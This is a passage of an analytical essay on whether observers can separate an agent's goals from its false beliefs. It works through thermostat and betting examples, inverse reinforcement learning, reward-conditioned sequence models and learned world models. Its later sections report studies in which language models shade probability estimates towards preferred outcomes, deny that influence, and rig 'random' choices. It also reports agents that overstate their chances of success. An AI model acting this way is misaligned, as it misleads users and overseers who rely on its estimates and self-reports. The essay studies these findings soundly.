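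Ngo also distinguishes control from selection. A rocket locked on to a target uses control, repeatedly checking and correcting its course. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so the student first has to use selection, choosing between plans by how likely they are to succeed. The original setpoint criterion suits the rocket, but an observer has to look at forecasts to find the student's goal.

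But Ngo suggests that the student's choices may themselves serve a control process that maintains an identity such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". People choose plans that fit the identity, and they also avoid evidence against it.

The criterion, as worded, does not exclude a system that closes the gap by changing what it senses without changing the world. A thermostat that could move its thermometer next to a lamp would get a reading of 20 while the room stayed at 17. It would pass, because its reading would have changed and its stored value would not. The observer therefore has to check the room as well as the reading. Similarly, someone's description of themselves as generous works as a goal when it leads them to give more money away, but becomes a biased belief when they protect it by avoiding finding out how little they give.

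## Can behaviour alone show which of the two an agent has?

Two thermostats control identical rooms. One has a setpoint of 21 degrees and believes that its sensor is accurate. The other has a setpoint of 20 degrees and believes that its sensor reads one degree too high. When both sensors read 20.5, the first thermostat estimates that its room is at 20.5 and the second estimates that its room is at 19.5, so each estimate is half a degree below the setpoint. Both run their heaters until the reading reaches 21.

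Each heater's behaviour depends only on the sum of the setpoint and the believed bias, which is 21 + 0 for one thermostat and 20 + 1 for the other. A setpoint of 25 and a belief that the sensor reads four degrees too low would produce the same behaviour. Records from a hundred winters would allow a very precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how much of it is setpoint and how much is believed bias.

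Checking the true temperature doesn't tell the two thermostats apart either. If the sensors are accurate, both rooms settle at 21, and the thermostat with a setpoint of 20 has a false belief about its sensor. If the sensors read one degree high, both rooms settle at 20, and the thermostat that treats its sensor as accurate has the false belief. An observer could use the amended setpoint criterion to identify each setpoint, but only if they could see the stored values.

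### The same bets from different beliefs

Choices under uncertainty have the same problem, except that the two parts, probability and value, are multiplied. Suppose Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and money is worth twice as much to her if it rains, because she will need a taxi. She is offered a bet that pays x pounds if it rains and costs y pounds if it doesn't. She should accept if ½ · 2 · x is more than ½ · 1 · y, that is, if 2x is more than y. Bob values money the same in any weather but gives rain a probability of 2/3. He should accept if 2/3 · x is more than 1/3 · y, which is the same condition, so we can't tell them apart by which bets on the weather they accept.

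*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result for two possible states. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can fit the same choices if it is paired with a suitable way of valuing money in each state.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she weights recovery at 0.3 (3 × 0.1) and no recovery at 0.9 when she bets. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude from her bets that she gave recovery a 25% chance (0.3 out of 1.2). Savage admitted that the problem was serious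 but was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

The mistake is harmless if the aim is only to predict choices. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that every matching pair of beliefs and values predicts the same insurance choices for the wife. But the mistake matters when someone needs to know the belief itself, as in Tsakas's example of an investor who asks a property expert about house prices. The investor needs the expert's forecast, not a prediction of what the expert will buy.

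New evidence doesn't necessarily distinguish Ann from Bob. Suppose a barometer falls on 80% of days when rain is coming and on 20% of other days. When it falls, Bayes' rule changes the odds at which each of them will bet from 2:1 to 8:1. A long record is more useful for telling them apart. If it rains on half of the next thousand days, Bob should lower his probability to about 1/2 and start refusing bets that Ann still accepts. If he keeps it at 2/3 regardless of the record, he will go on betting exactly as she does. Stubborn predictions work the same way, since a belief that no evidence changes can produce the same behaviour as a preference indefinitely.

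### Trading costs for prior beliefs

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. According to the complete class theorem, any admissible rule is the best choice for at least one pair of prior beliefs and loss function, where the loss function measures how bad each action is in each state. An observer can therefore always find a pair that explains admissible behaviour, but more than one pair will explain it. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) write in *Observing the Observer (I)* that the pair is "never unique".

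Active inference researchers have used this freedom to do without loss functions. In their 2012 paper on value, Friston and colleagues cite the theorem and note that different combinations of priors and loss functions can produce the same decisions. They therefore replace the loss function with the agent's expectation that it will follow the low-loss path.

For the weather bets, this amounts to describing Ann as if she were Bob. The description predicts her bets correctly, but its figure of 2/3 combines what she expects with what she cares about. The theorem allows this redescription, but it doesn't show that anyone's brain stores goals as beliefs. It would also allow someone to describe Bob as if he were Ann.

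Friston and colleagues add that priors can specify some behaviour that a value function over states can't. Handwriting, for example, involves loops, and a hand that only moved towards more valuable positions would never go round one. Values that attach only to states do have this limit, but a reward for each movement in the right direction would also keep the hand going round, so the example isn't evidence that the goal must be a belief.

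Daunizeau and colleagues treat this as a practical problem for experimenters. They model how a person forms beliefs from what they see, and separately how those beliefs and the person's losses lead to a response. They put priors on the unknown parts of both models, then compare candidate pairs of models by how well they explain the responses, penalising complexity. This can produce a single answer, but it depends on what the experimenter assumed about the person beforehand.

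### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who assumes very little about an agent cannot work out its preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. It includes the agent's false beliefs and errors of reasoning, so one thermostat's belief about its sensor would be part of its planner.

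Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any agent but are no use to anyone:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
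- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An explanation counts as simpler here if a shorter computer program can write out its planner and reward. Given a program for any correct pair, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the useless explanations. The programs for the useless explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for a correct explanation, and they may be shorter than the program for the sensible one.

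An agent that wants a warm room and plans well behaves identically to one that hates warm rooms and gets every decision backwards. The second description adds only two minus signs, one to the agent's preferences and one to its decision rule, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first.

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. A language could be invented in which the sensible explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. They also assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, which makes the result stronger because further observation would add nothing.

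They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, and support this by pointing to how untidy human reasoning is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. This is weak evidence about a thermostat or a small neural network, whose real planner might be short. But the sign reversal would still be a problem for such systems.

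People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they couldn't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

### Finding a false belief when the goal is known

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much must be assumed to infer an agent's rewards and beliefs from its behaviour. By their count, 20 numbers describe the policy of an agent with ten states and three actions, but it takes 321 to describe its rewards, its beliefs about transitions and its discounting of the future. A common remedy is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. This can make the rewards easier to find, but it can't help detect a biased belief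 because it rules one out in advance.

The opposite remedy is to study agents whose goals are known. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming this goal and restricting what the players might believe, researchers can infer from the directions of their serves how the players think each direction affects their chances of winning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and mentions a similar approach to driving, which estimates a driver's skill by assuming the driver doesn't want to hit obstacles.

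Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method of this kind. It assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that would work well if their beliefs about the world's dynamics were true. The method then looks for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable, given the known reward for each task.

With only one task, the method can attribute an absurdly optimistic belief to a person. If the person is trying to reach a target, a model in which every action leads to the target can explain whatever they do. Adding tasks with other targets helps because the same beliefs then have to explain behaviour in every task. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that were possible in the real world.

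Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. An assistant used this inferred expectation to estimate where each player meant the craft to go, and chose actions that would take it there. With its help, players crashed less often, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

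This is decent evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

Inferring goals and beliefs together is harder. In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues found that doing so recovered rewards much less accurately than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) did recover both from a simulated agent. It assumed that the agent acted as well as possible given its beliefs, and it searched only among agents trained for a defined range of tasks. Those restrictions exclude the useless explanations,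 but someone studying an unfamiliar agent would need reasons to accept the restrictions.

### Questions in which one side cancels

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, look for goals when beliefs may be wrong. Instead of watching someone act, they propose showing them two short sequences of states and actions and asking which they prefer. They assume that the person scores each sequence by

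rewards during the sequence + expected future reward from its final state

Suppose a person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure on its right. They wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a sequence that ends at the left edge. A learner that assumed their beliefs were correct would conclude that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's formula can instead give the left edge a high expected future reward and no reward of its own. Enough comparisons between sequences can distinguish these two explanations, because a state's own reward counts whenever a sequence passes through it, while its expected future reward counts only when a sequence ends there.

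They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both sequences ended in the same state, because the expected future reward was then the same for both and cancelled out.

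The method separates goals from beliefs about the future, but it assumes that the person knows what each sequence shows. Someone who thought every displayed temperature was one degree too high would choose sequences showing 21 degrees when they wanted 20, and the method would record a preference for 21. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how to recover the goals of people who judge by what they observe, but it starts with cases where the researcher already has a model of their beliefs.

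Tsakas uses cancellation for the opposite purpose, to find a belief when values also affect how someone bets. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial that gives him either a new drug or a placebo, with equal probability. His wife cares whether he recovers, but not which treatment he took, given the outcome. If a bet about the treatment applies only if he recovers, money is worth the same to her whichever he took, so the bet reveals how likely she thinks each treatment is, given that he recovers. The same method works for bets that apply only if he doesn't recover.

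Suppose these bets show that she thinks the probability that he got the placebo is 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. These average to the known 50% chance of getting the placebo only if she thinks his overall chance of recovery is 20%. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.25 · 0.2 / 0.5, or 10%, which is her original belief. Her ordinary bets on his recovery then show that money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered.

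### A known goal in an unfamiliar setting

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent's beliefs were accurate during training, may still be unable to tell from its behaviour what it will do outside training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much uncertainty remains in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, say tablets and injections. It has learned exactly how often each works. Doctors now want to use it for patients taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had. Among those 40%, injections always worked and tablets worked half the time. This gives injections an advantage of 0.2, averaged over all patients.

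But no one has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The system might believe that injections would work for all of them and tablets for none, or the reverse. Its estimate of the overall advantage of injections could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the doctors can't tell which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the training data. In one, injections work for 80% of the new patients and tablets for 20%, while in the other the figures are 40% and 80%.

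Observing the system in more environments narrows the range, provided its beliefs are accurate there too. The range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88 if the system's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's real goal relates to the outcome the doctors measure, the system's behaviour rules out nothing.

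### Which changes break the tie

Some changes would separate the two thermostats, and others wouldn't. This table shows the reading at which each heater stops, assuming that neither thermostat revises its belief about its original sensor:

| Change | Setpoint 21, trusts its sensor | Setpoint 20, believes its sensor reads one degree high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 |
| Colder weather | 21 | 21 |
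| Owner lowers both setpoints by 2 degrees | 19 | 19 |
| Owner changes both setpoints to 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Owner installs new sensors that both trust | 21 | 20 |

Colder weather makes the heaters work harder but doesn't change the setpoint or the belief. Lowering both setpoints by the same amount changes the sum equally for both heaters. Setting both to 18 does separate goals from beliefs, because the observer then knows the goal, as in the Lunar Lander study, and any remaining difference must come from the beliefs. The new sensors remove the biased belief and leave the goal unchanged.

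Changing what actions lead to can distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour in one environment. Suppose one walker wants bread, and another likes turning left at the church. They take the same route as long as the bakery is on the left. If it moves to the right, and both know this, the first walker turns right while the second still turns left. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021, according to Rawat and Rust, that observing an agent in two environments can identify its rewards, up to a constant, if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough.

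The walker who wants bread has to know about the move, though. Otherwise both walkers will still turn left, and an observer could mistake a false belief for a liking for left turns. A useful test changes the environment and gives the agent a chance to find out. If a walker starts turning right after seeing the empty shop, that is good evidence that they had a false belief. If they keep turning left, they may like turning left, or they may hold a belief that evidence doesn't change.

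Even the new sensors distinguish the thermostats only if the observer assumes something about their beliefs. A third thermostat might have a setpoint of 21, trust the old sensor and believe that the new one reads one degree too low. Its heater would stop at 21 with the old sensor and at 20 with the new one, exactly like the thermostat with a setpoint of 20. More sensors wouldn't rule this out if the thermostat could have a separate belief about each of them. The observer would need to know how the thermostat forms its beliefs, or look inside it.

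## Do trained networks keep preferences and forecasts apart?

Researchers who train a neural network have evidence besides its behaviour, because they know what data it learned from and what its training rewarded. They have looked for effects of goals on forecasts in sequence models conditioned on a high reward, in agents that learn a model of their world, and in language models.

### Asking a network for a high score

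A Decision Transformer learns from recordings of other agents. Each step of a recording gives the state, the action and how much reward the agent went on to collect, and the network learns to predict the next action from these. To use it, someone sets a high reward target, and the network produces the kind of action that usually came next in recordings that reached the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with estimating how valuable an action is.

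The user types in the target as a number, so the goal is easy to change. But the network treats that number as a fact about how the episode will turn out. The assumption of success changes the estimated odds of chance events, as it did for the driver who became almost sure that the bridge was open.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the problem with a small gambling task that has three actions. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average to −2.5. The third is also a bad gamble. The recordings contain each action equally often. Of the recordings that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the second action. A network given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and averages 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5), or about −0.17. More recordings don't help, because the proportions stay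 the same. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on this task, and it averaged −0.02 even with the target that worked best.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first yields 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0, and the second yields 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A Decision Transformer given a target return of 10 picks the first action, despite its lower average, because the second never yields 10.

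They found the same preference for the gamble in the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions and then searches for the predicted sequence with the highest return. Even if this network correctly predicts that 10 and −10 are equally likely, its search keeps the sequence in which the agent receives 10. The Decision Transformer outputs only actions, so it has no separate forecast to check. The same gamble can therefore come from a network with an accurate forecast or from one with no explicit forecast.

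These findings are four years old, and both papers proposed remedies. Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, such a network can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an agent reached it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does next. A return of 1 fails this condition because knowing that a gamble earned 1 reveals that it won. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups and adjusts the groups until knowing a recording's group doesn't help to predict chance events. It then replaces each recording's return with its group's average return. If each group contains only one action, only recordings of the safe action are labeled 1.

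ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task. In Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 and the Decision Transformer 0.80. In the puzzle game 2048, they scored 0.81 and 0.57. Villaflor and colleagues trained separate models for the agent's behaviour and for the world, and chose behaviour that did well in the worst future the world model predicted. This is more cautious than maximising the average, but it no longer assumes that events outside the agent's control will turn out well.

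*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) cites later variants that use estimates of how good an action is. An accurate estimate averages over good and bad luck, so these variants should be less exposed to the problem, which remains in the original method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including that the environment is nearly deterministic. Researchers can fix the problem by changing what the network conditions on, but not by making the network larger.

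### A world model that never sees the reward

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, built an agent that keeps its goal out of its world model. Its networks start untrained and learn how the agent's actions change what it observes. They are trained to fit recorded observations, without using the reward. The task is specified only by a preference distribution over observations, proportional to exp(reward), which the agent uses for planning. Nuijten and de Vries wrote this distribution themselves, so the agent didn't have to learn it.

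While planning, the agent adjusts its rule for choosing actions but keeps the learned model's transition probabilities fixed. This is Levine's remedy for plans that assume good luck.

They tested the agent on four control problems in which it has to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gives no hint of which way to go. They ran the agent 10 times on each problem, for 10 episodes each. The table gives the average share of steps that each method spent in the goal region in the tenth episode:

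| Problem | Full agent | Same agent without the information terms | Best of the other methods | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (hold it upright) | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Cart-pole (hold a pole upright on a cart) | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |
| Acrobot (swing a two-part arm above a line) | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |

The mountain-car figures are a weak measure of skill, because a car that gets over the hilltop stays there unless it drives back. Even a car driven at random spends 32% of its steps in the goal region.

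The version without the information terms has the same kind of world model and the same preference as the full agent, but no drive to explore. It plans 40 steps ahead. If none of the futures it can simulate reaches the goal, it rates them all equally bad and stays near its start. On the cart-pole, random movements often swing the pole past upright, so it finds the goal by chance and does as well as the full agent.

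This is good evidence that an agent can learn a neural world model from scratch while its goal stays in a separate distribution. But it isn't evidence that the separation caused the success, because the version that failed on three of the problems had the same separation. The comparison also didn't include an agent that could change its transition probabilities while planning. Such an agent might not have done much worse, since the simulators added only small random disturbances, so there was little luck for it to count on.

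A separate preference doesn't make the forecasts accurate either. When Nuijten and de Vries put walls close to the cart, neither their agent nor any other method succeeded in any of six runs. Their model is built for smooth motion and can't represent a collision, so the agent had a false belief about walls that was unrelated to its preference. Steps with collisions made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed.

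### A world model trained for reward

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, did the opposite and trained the world model and the policy for the same objective. Both had to produce sequences of events that look realistic and earn a high return. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best model under this objective isn't accurate in a world that involves chance. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to

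true probability × return

Suppose a thermostat learned its model this way. Its furnace warms the room 80% of the time, and the return is 9 for a warm room and 1 for a cold one. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its return gives 7.2 for warm and 0.2 for cold, so the model forecasts a 97% chance of a warm room. If the owner starts storing wine and swaps the two returns, the products become 0.8 and 1.8, and a retrained model forecasts a 31% chance. The forecast for the same plan changed with the preference, so it is an optimistic belief.

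Eysenbach and colleagues saw this effect in a 10-by-10 grid where random disturbances were equally likely to push the agent to any neighbouring square, but the learned model predicted that they would push it towards the goal. In a simulated robot task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. In another, it overestimated how likely a running robot was to stay upright after tripping. The physics in these two tasks has no randomness, so according to the theory the learned model should be accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the errors to the networks' limited capacity, which makes predictable events look random and so allows the model to be optimistic about them.

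This bias is more lasting than the driver's optimism about the bridge, because training wrote it into the agent's only world model.

In the grid, the optimistic agent also learned faster than one with the correct model, perhaps because imagined good luck led it to the goal sooner. The full method penalizes the policy for relying on transitions that are unlikely in the real world. With the right penalty, the agent's score can't exceed the logarithm of its true expected return, so the agent doesn't overestimate how well it will do, even though its model is too optimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the penalty from the policy's reward in the robot tasks because it discouraged exploration.

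Other agents train the world model to make predicted values accurate rather than high. The influential MuZero, for example, learns a model whose imagined states should have the same value as the real ones. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that if the model's predictions involve chance, this kind of training can also produce a wrong model, one whose predicted values vary too little.

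For example, suppose a warm room is worth 1 and a cold one 0, and the model imagines only those two outcomes. A simple version of the training draws one imagined room and one real room, and penalises the squared difference in value. If the real room is warm 80% of the time and the model gives warmth a probability of p, the average penalty is 0.8 − 0.6p. This is lowest at p = 1, so training pushes p to 1. If the real room is warm only 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.3 + 0.4p, and training pushes p to 0. Training therefore exaggerates the probability of the more likely outcome, whether or not that outcome has the higher value.

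Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's training by subtracting an estimate of the variance, and recommend learning the values separately with a standard method. *λ-models* (2023) had already found that MuZero's method is sound in deterministic environments, but that in random ones, training the model and the values together gets both wrong. So using values to train a world model can distort its forecasts without making them optimistic.

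### Predictors that act

A language model seems to have no separate place for preferences, because it learns to predict text. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models are unusual active inference agents. Training corresponds to perception, since the network changes to fit the text it reads. Its outputs count as actions, since people publish them, follow their advice or feed them into other software. Kulveit and colleagues think language models mainly lack a tight feedback loop between action and perception. Their outputs change the world a little, but those changes affect training only when developers build the next model, about once a year at the time.

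They describe three ways to tighten the loop. A model's published text can end up in the training data of its successor, developers can train on conversations with users, or the model can learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. They predict from the theory, without having run an experiment, that a model in a tight loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview about the paper, Filan objects that the loop already closes whenever a model writes, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Kulveit largely agrees, but replies that this doesn't change what the network has learned. When a coding agent runs a program and reads the result, that doesn't change what its network has learned either, unless someone later trains it on the record.

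Kulveit also says in the interview that a network trained only to predict text has no equivalent of the fixed prior that keeps a body near 37 degrees. Later training is meant to supply something similar by fixing the model's expectation of what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubts that these expectations are fundamental, because people can undo a large model's safety training for less than a hundred dollars. But an expectation can be easy to change and still work as a setpoint, as a thermostat's setting does.

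If this picture is right, forecasts and preferences are hard to separate in a language model. When a user asks it for a probability, its answer is both a report about the world and an action, so anything that shapes the model's actions could also shape the answer.

### When the model cares about the answer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their forecasts. They asked models for the probability that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. In each prompt, the user mentioned considering an investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied the company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. Other Claude models also leaned towards Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

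The effects were small, and some models may have taken the question to be about that company's prospects. A second test makes it less likely that this misreading fully explains the effects. The user quoted a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that *any* company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

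A more artificial test produced larger effects. The researchers asked the models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and noted the median answer. Then they asked again, adding that the user had a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above the median would send a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. The other version swapped the causes. A model that ignored the bet would send the donation to the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent it there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

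In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and moved to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before answering 36 million. When it reached 48 million, it described that figure as its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed. Claude models often denied in this way that the cause had any influence on their estimates. Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, often wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that would help the good cause.

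### Optimism, or numbers that don't add up?

A model could also favour good outcomes in general. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for this by asking 16 models about 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether a student would pass an exam. They asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, and calculated

skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

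Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative skew pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive skews, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews of 5.1 and 7.7 points.

These labels don't follow from the formula, which is equivalent to adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, and so treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% gets a skew of +10, as does one that gives success 30% and failure 80%. A consistent optimist that assigns 80% and 20% gets zero. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, would count as pessimistic.

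GPT-5.4-mini's average estimate was about 57% for success and about 56% for failure, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflating both rather than as directional optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43% for success and 49% for failure, so it rated failure as more likely. The scenarios have no true probabilities, so it is impossible to say whether that was too pessimistic.

The benchmark therefore doesn't show that most language models are optimistic, but the models it tested may not have a single forecast that their preferences then distort. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the skew disappeared. When they had to estimate the probability themselves, their answers to the two questions didn't add up to 100. Those answers would have added up to 100 if the models had been honestly reporting a single stored forecast.

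Later training also changes the numbers. Cho and Koshiyama compared models that had only learned to predict text with versions of the same models trained as chat assistants. Assistant training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Because both versions of each model had learned about the world from the same text, assistant training seems more likely to have changed how the models turn what they know into a number than to have taught them new facts about exams. But this comparison can't rule out a change in the underlying estimates.

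### A changed belief or a changed answer?

The giraffe test has an obvious explanation that involves no biased belief. The estimate determines where the money goes but doesn't affect giraffes, so a model that cared about the donation could believe one number and report another. The investment question is less clear-cut, because stating a lower probability can't stop a bubble from bursting. But it could encourage the user to invest, so a model that favoured Anthropic would have a reason to understate the probability.

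Another test by Betley and colleagues shows that a preference can change an answer without changing a belief. They asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities and let them look up the current time to the microsecond. A model could pick randomly by deciding, before it looked, that an even number meant the first activity. But models often looked at the time first and then chose a rule. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated a hike much higher than a nightclub, picked the hike twice using a different rule each time. Choosing the rule after seeing the time let it favor the hike without misreading the clock.

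Qwen3.6's open reasoning about the bet also suggests that it changed its answer. In one case, it calculated that an average of 118 spots per giraffe would land exactly on the threshold, and called 180 "safer".

Claude's reasoning is harder to interpret. Betley and colleagues suggest that it may intend to be unbiased but be unable to tell that it is failing, or that training may have punished admissions of bias. They also found that models tend to reason for longer when their first estimate falls on the bad side of the threshold. This alone could produce a large bias. Suppose a model makes up to three independent guesses, each equally likely to fall on either side, and stops as soon as one falls on the good side. It will end on the good side 7 times out of 8, even though no single guess is biased. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates also drifted towards the good side as it reasoned, so stopping early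 probably doesn't explain all of the bias.

A model that reasoned this way might sincerely accept its final number and so hold an optimistic belief for the rest of the conversation, much like a person who checks the evidence only until it looks favourable. But the bet can't have changed anything the network learned in training, because the same network gave both the higher and the lower estimates. At most, it changed an estimate the model made for that conversation.

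Betley and colleagues' main results come from models' outputs and actions, and both explanations fit much of that evidence. Telling them apart would require testing whether the model still uses the shifted number when the donation is no longer at stake, or whether the network contained a different estimate all along.

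## Which experiments would separate the two in a given network?

Suppose a trained network controls a delivery robot that keeps taking a shortcut through a market. The shortcut makes deliveries early on 60% of trips and late on the rest, while the main road always gets them done on time. The network may assign a high value to early delivery, or it may overestimate how often the shortcut is early.

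Suppose arriving on time is worth 1.5 to the robot and arriving late is worth nothing. A "keen" robot correctly gives the short cut a 0.6 chance of success and values an early arrival at 3, so the short cut is worth 0.6 · 3 = 1.8. A "hopeful" robot gives it a 0.9 chance and values an early arrival at 2, so the short cut is also worth 1.8. Both take the short cut, but the hopeful robot would take the main road if it knew the real odds. A "stubborn" robot is like the hopeful one, except that no evidence can change its 0.9 estimate.

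If nothing interferes, six kinds of test give these results:

| Test | Keen robot | Hopeful robot | Stubborn robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a trip it doesn't control | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Evidence from 100 trips, 60 of them early | Keeps to the short cut | Switches to the main road | Keeps to the short cut |
| Insurance against a late arrival | Buys | Declines | Declines |
| Being early becomes worth no more than being on time | Switches | Switches | Switches |
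| The short cut starts working only 30% of the time | Switches once it learns this | Switches once it learns this | Keeps to the short cut |
| Editing the number that makes the short cut attractive | Route changes, forecast doesn't | Both change | Both change |
| An accurate world model replaces the old one | Keeps to the short cut | Switches | Switches |

(The fourth and fifth rows are two halves of one test.)

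### Taking away control

An agent that controls an outcome can be right to expect what it wants. For example, a thermostat's prediction of a warm room is accurate if its heater is good. An experimenter could remove this complication by telling the robot that another vehicle will take the short cut whatever happens, then asking how likely that vehicle is to arrive early.

The test can miss optimism that arises only during planning. The driver who assumed success still had an accurate world model and would use it to answer a question about somebody else's trip. The experimenter should therefore also read the forecast the robot uses for its own plan.

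The wording of the question matters too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. The estimates were most accurate when the prompt presented the assessment as a search for bugs.

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the models' control over the outcome but didn't ask for probabilities. Language models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a square that added 15 points or one that subtracted 15. In half the runs, the models received a message giving the destination three steps ahead. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity, a pattern across many units, that separated good outcomes from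 bad ones.

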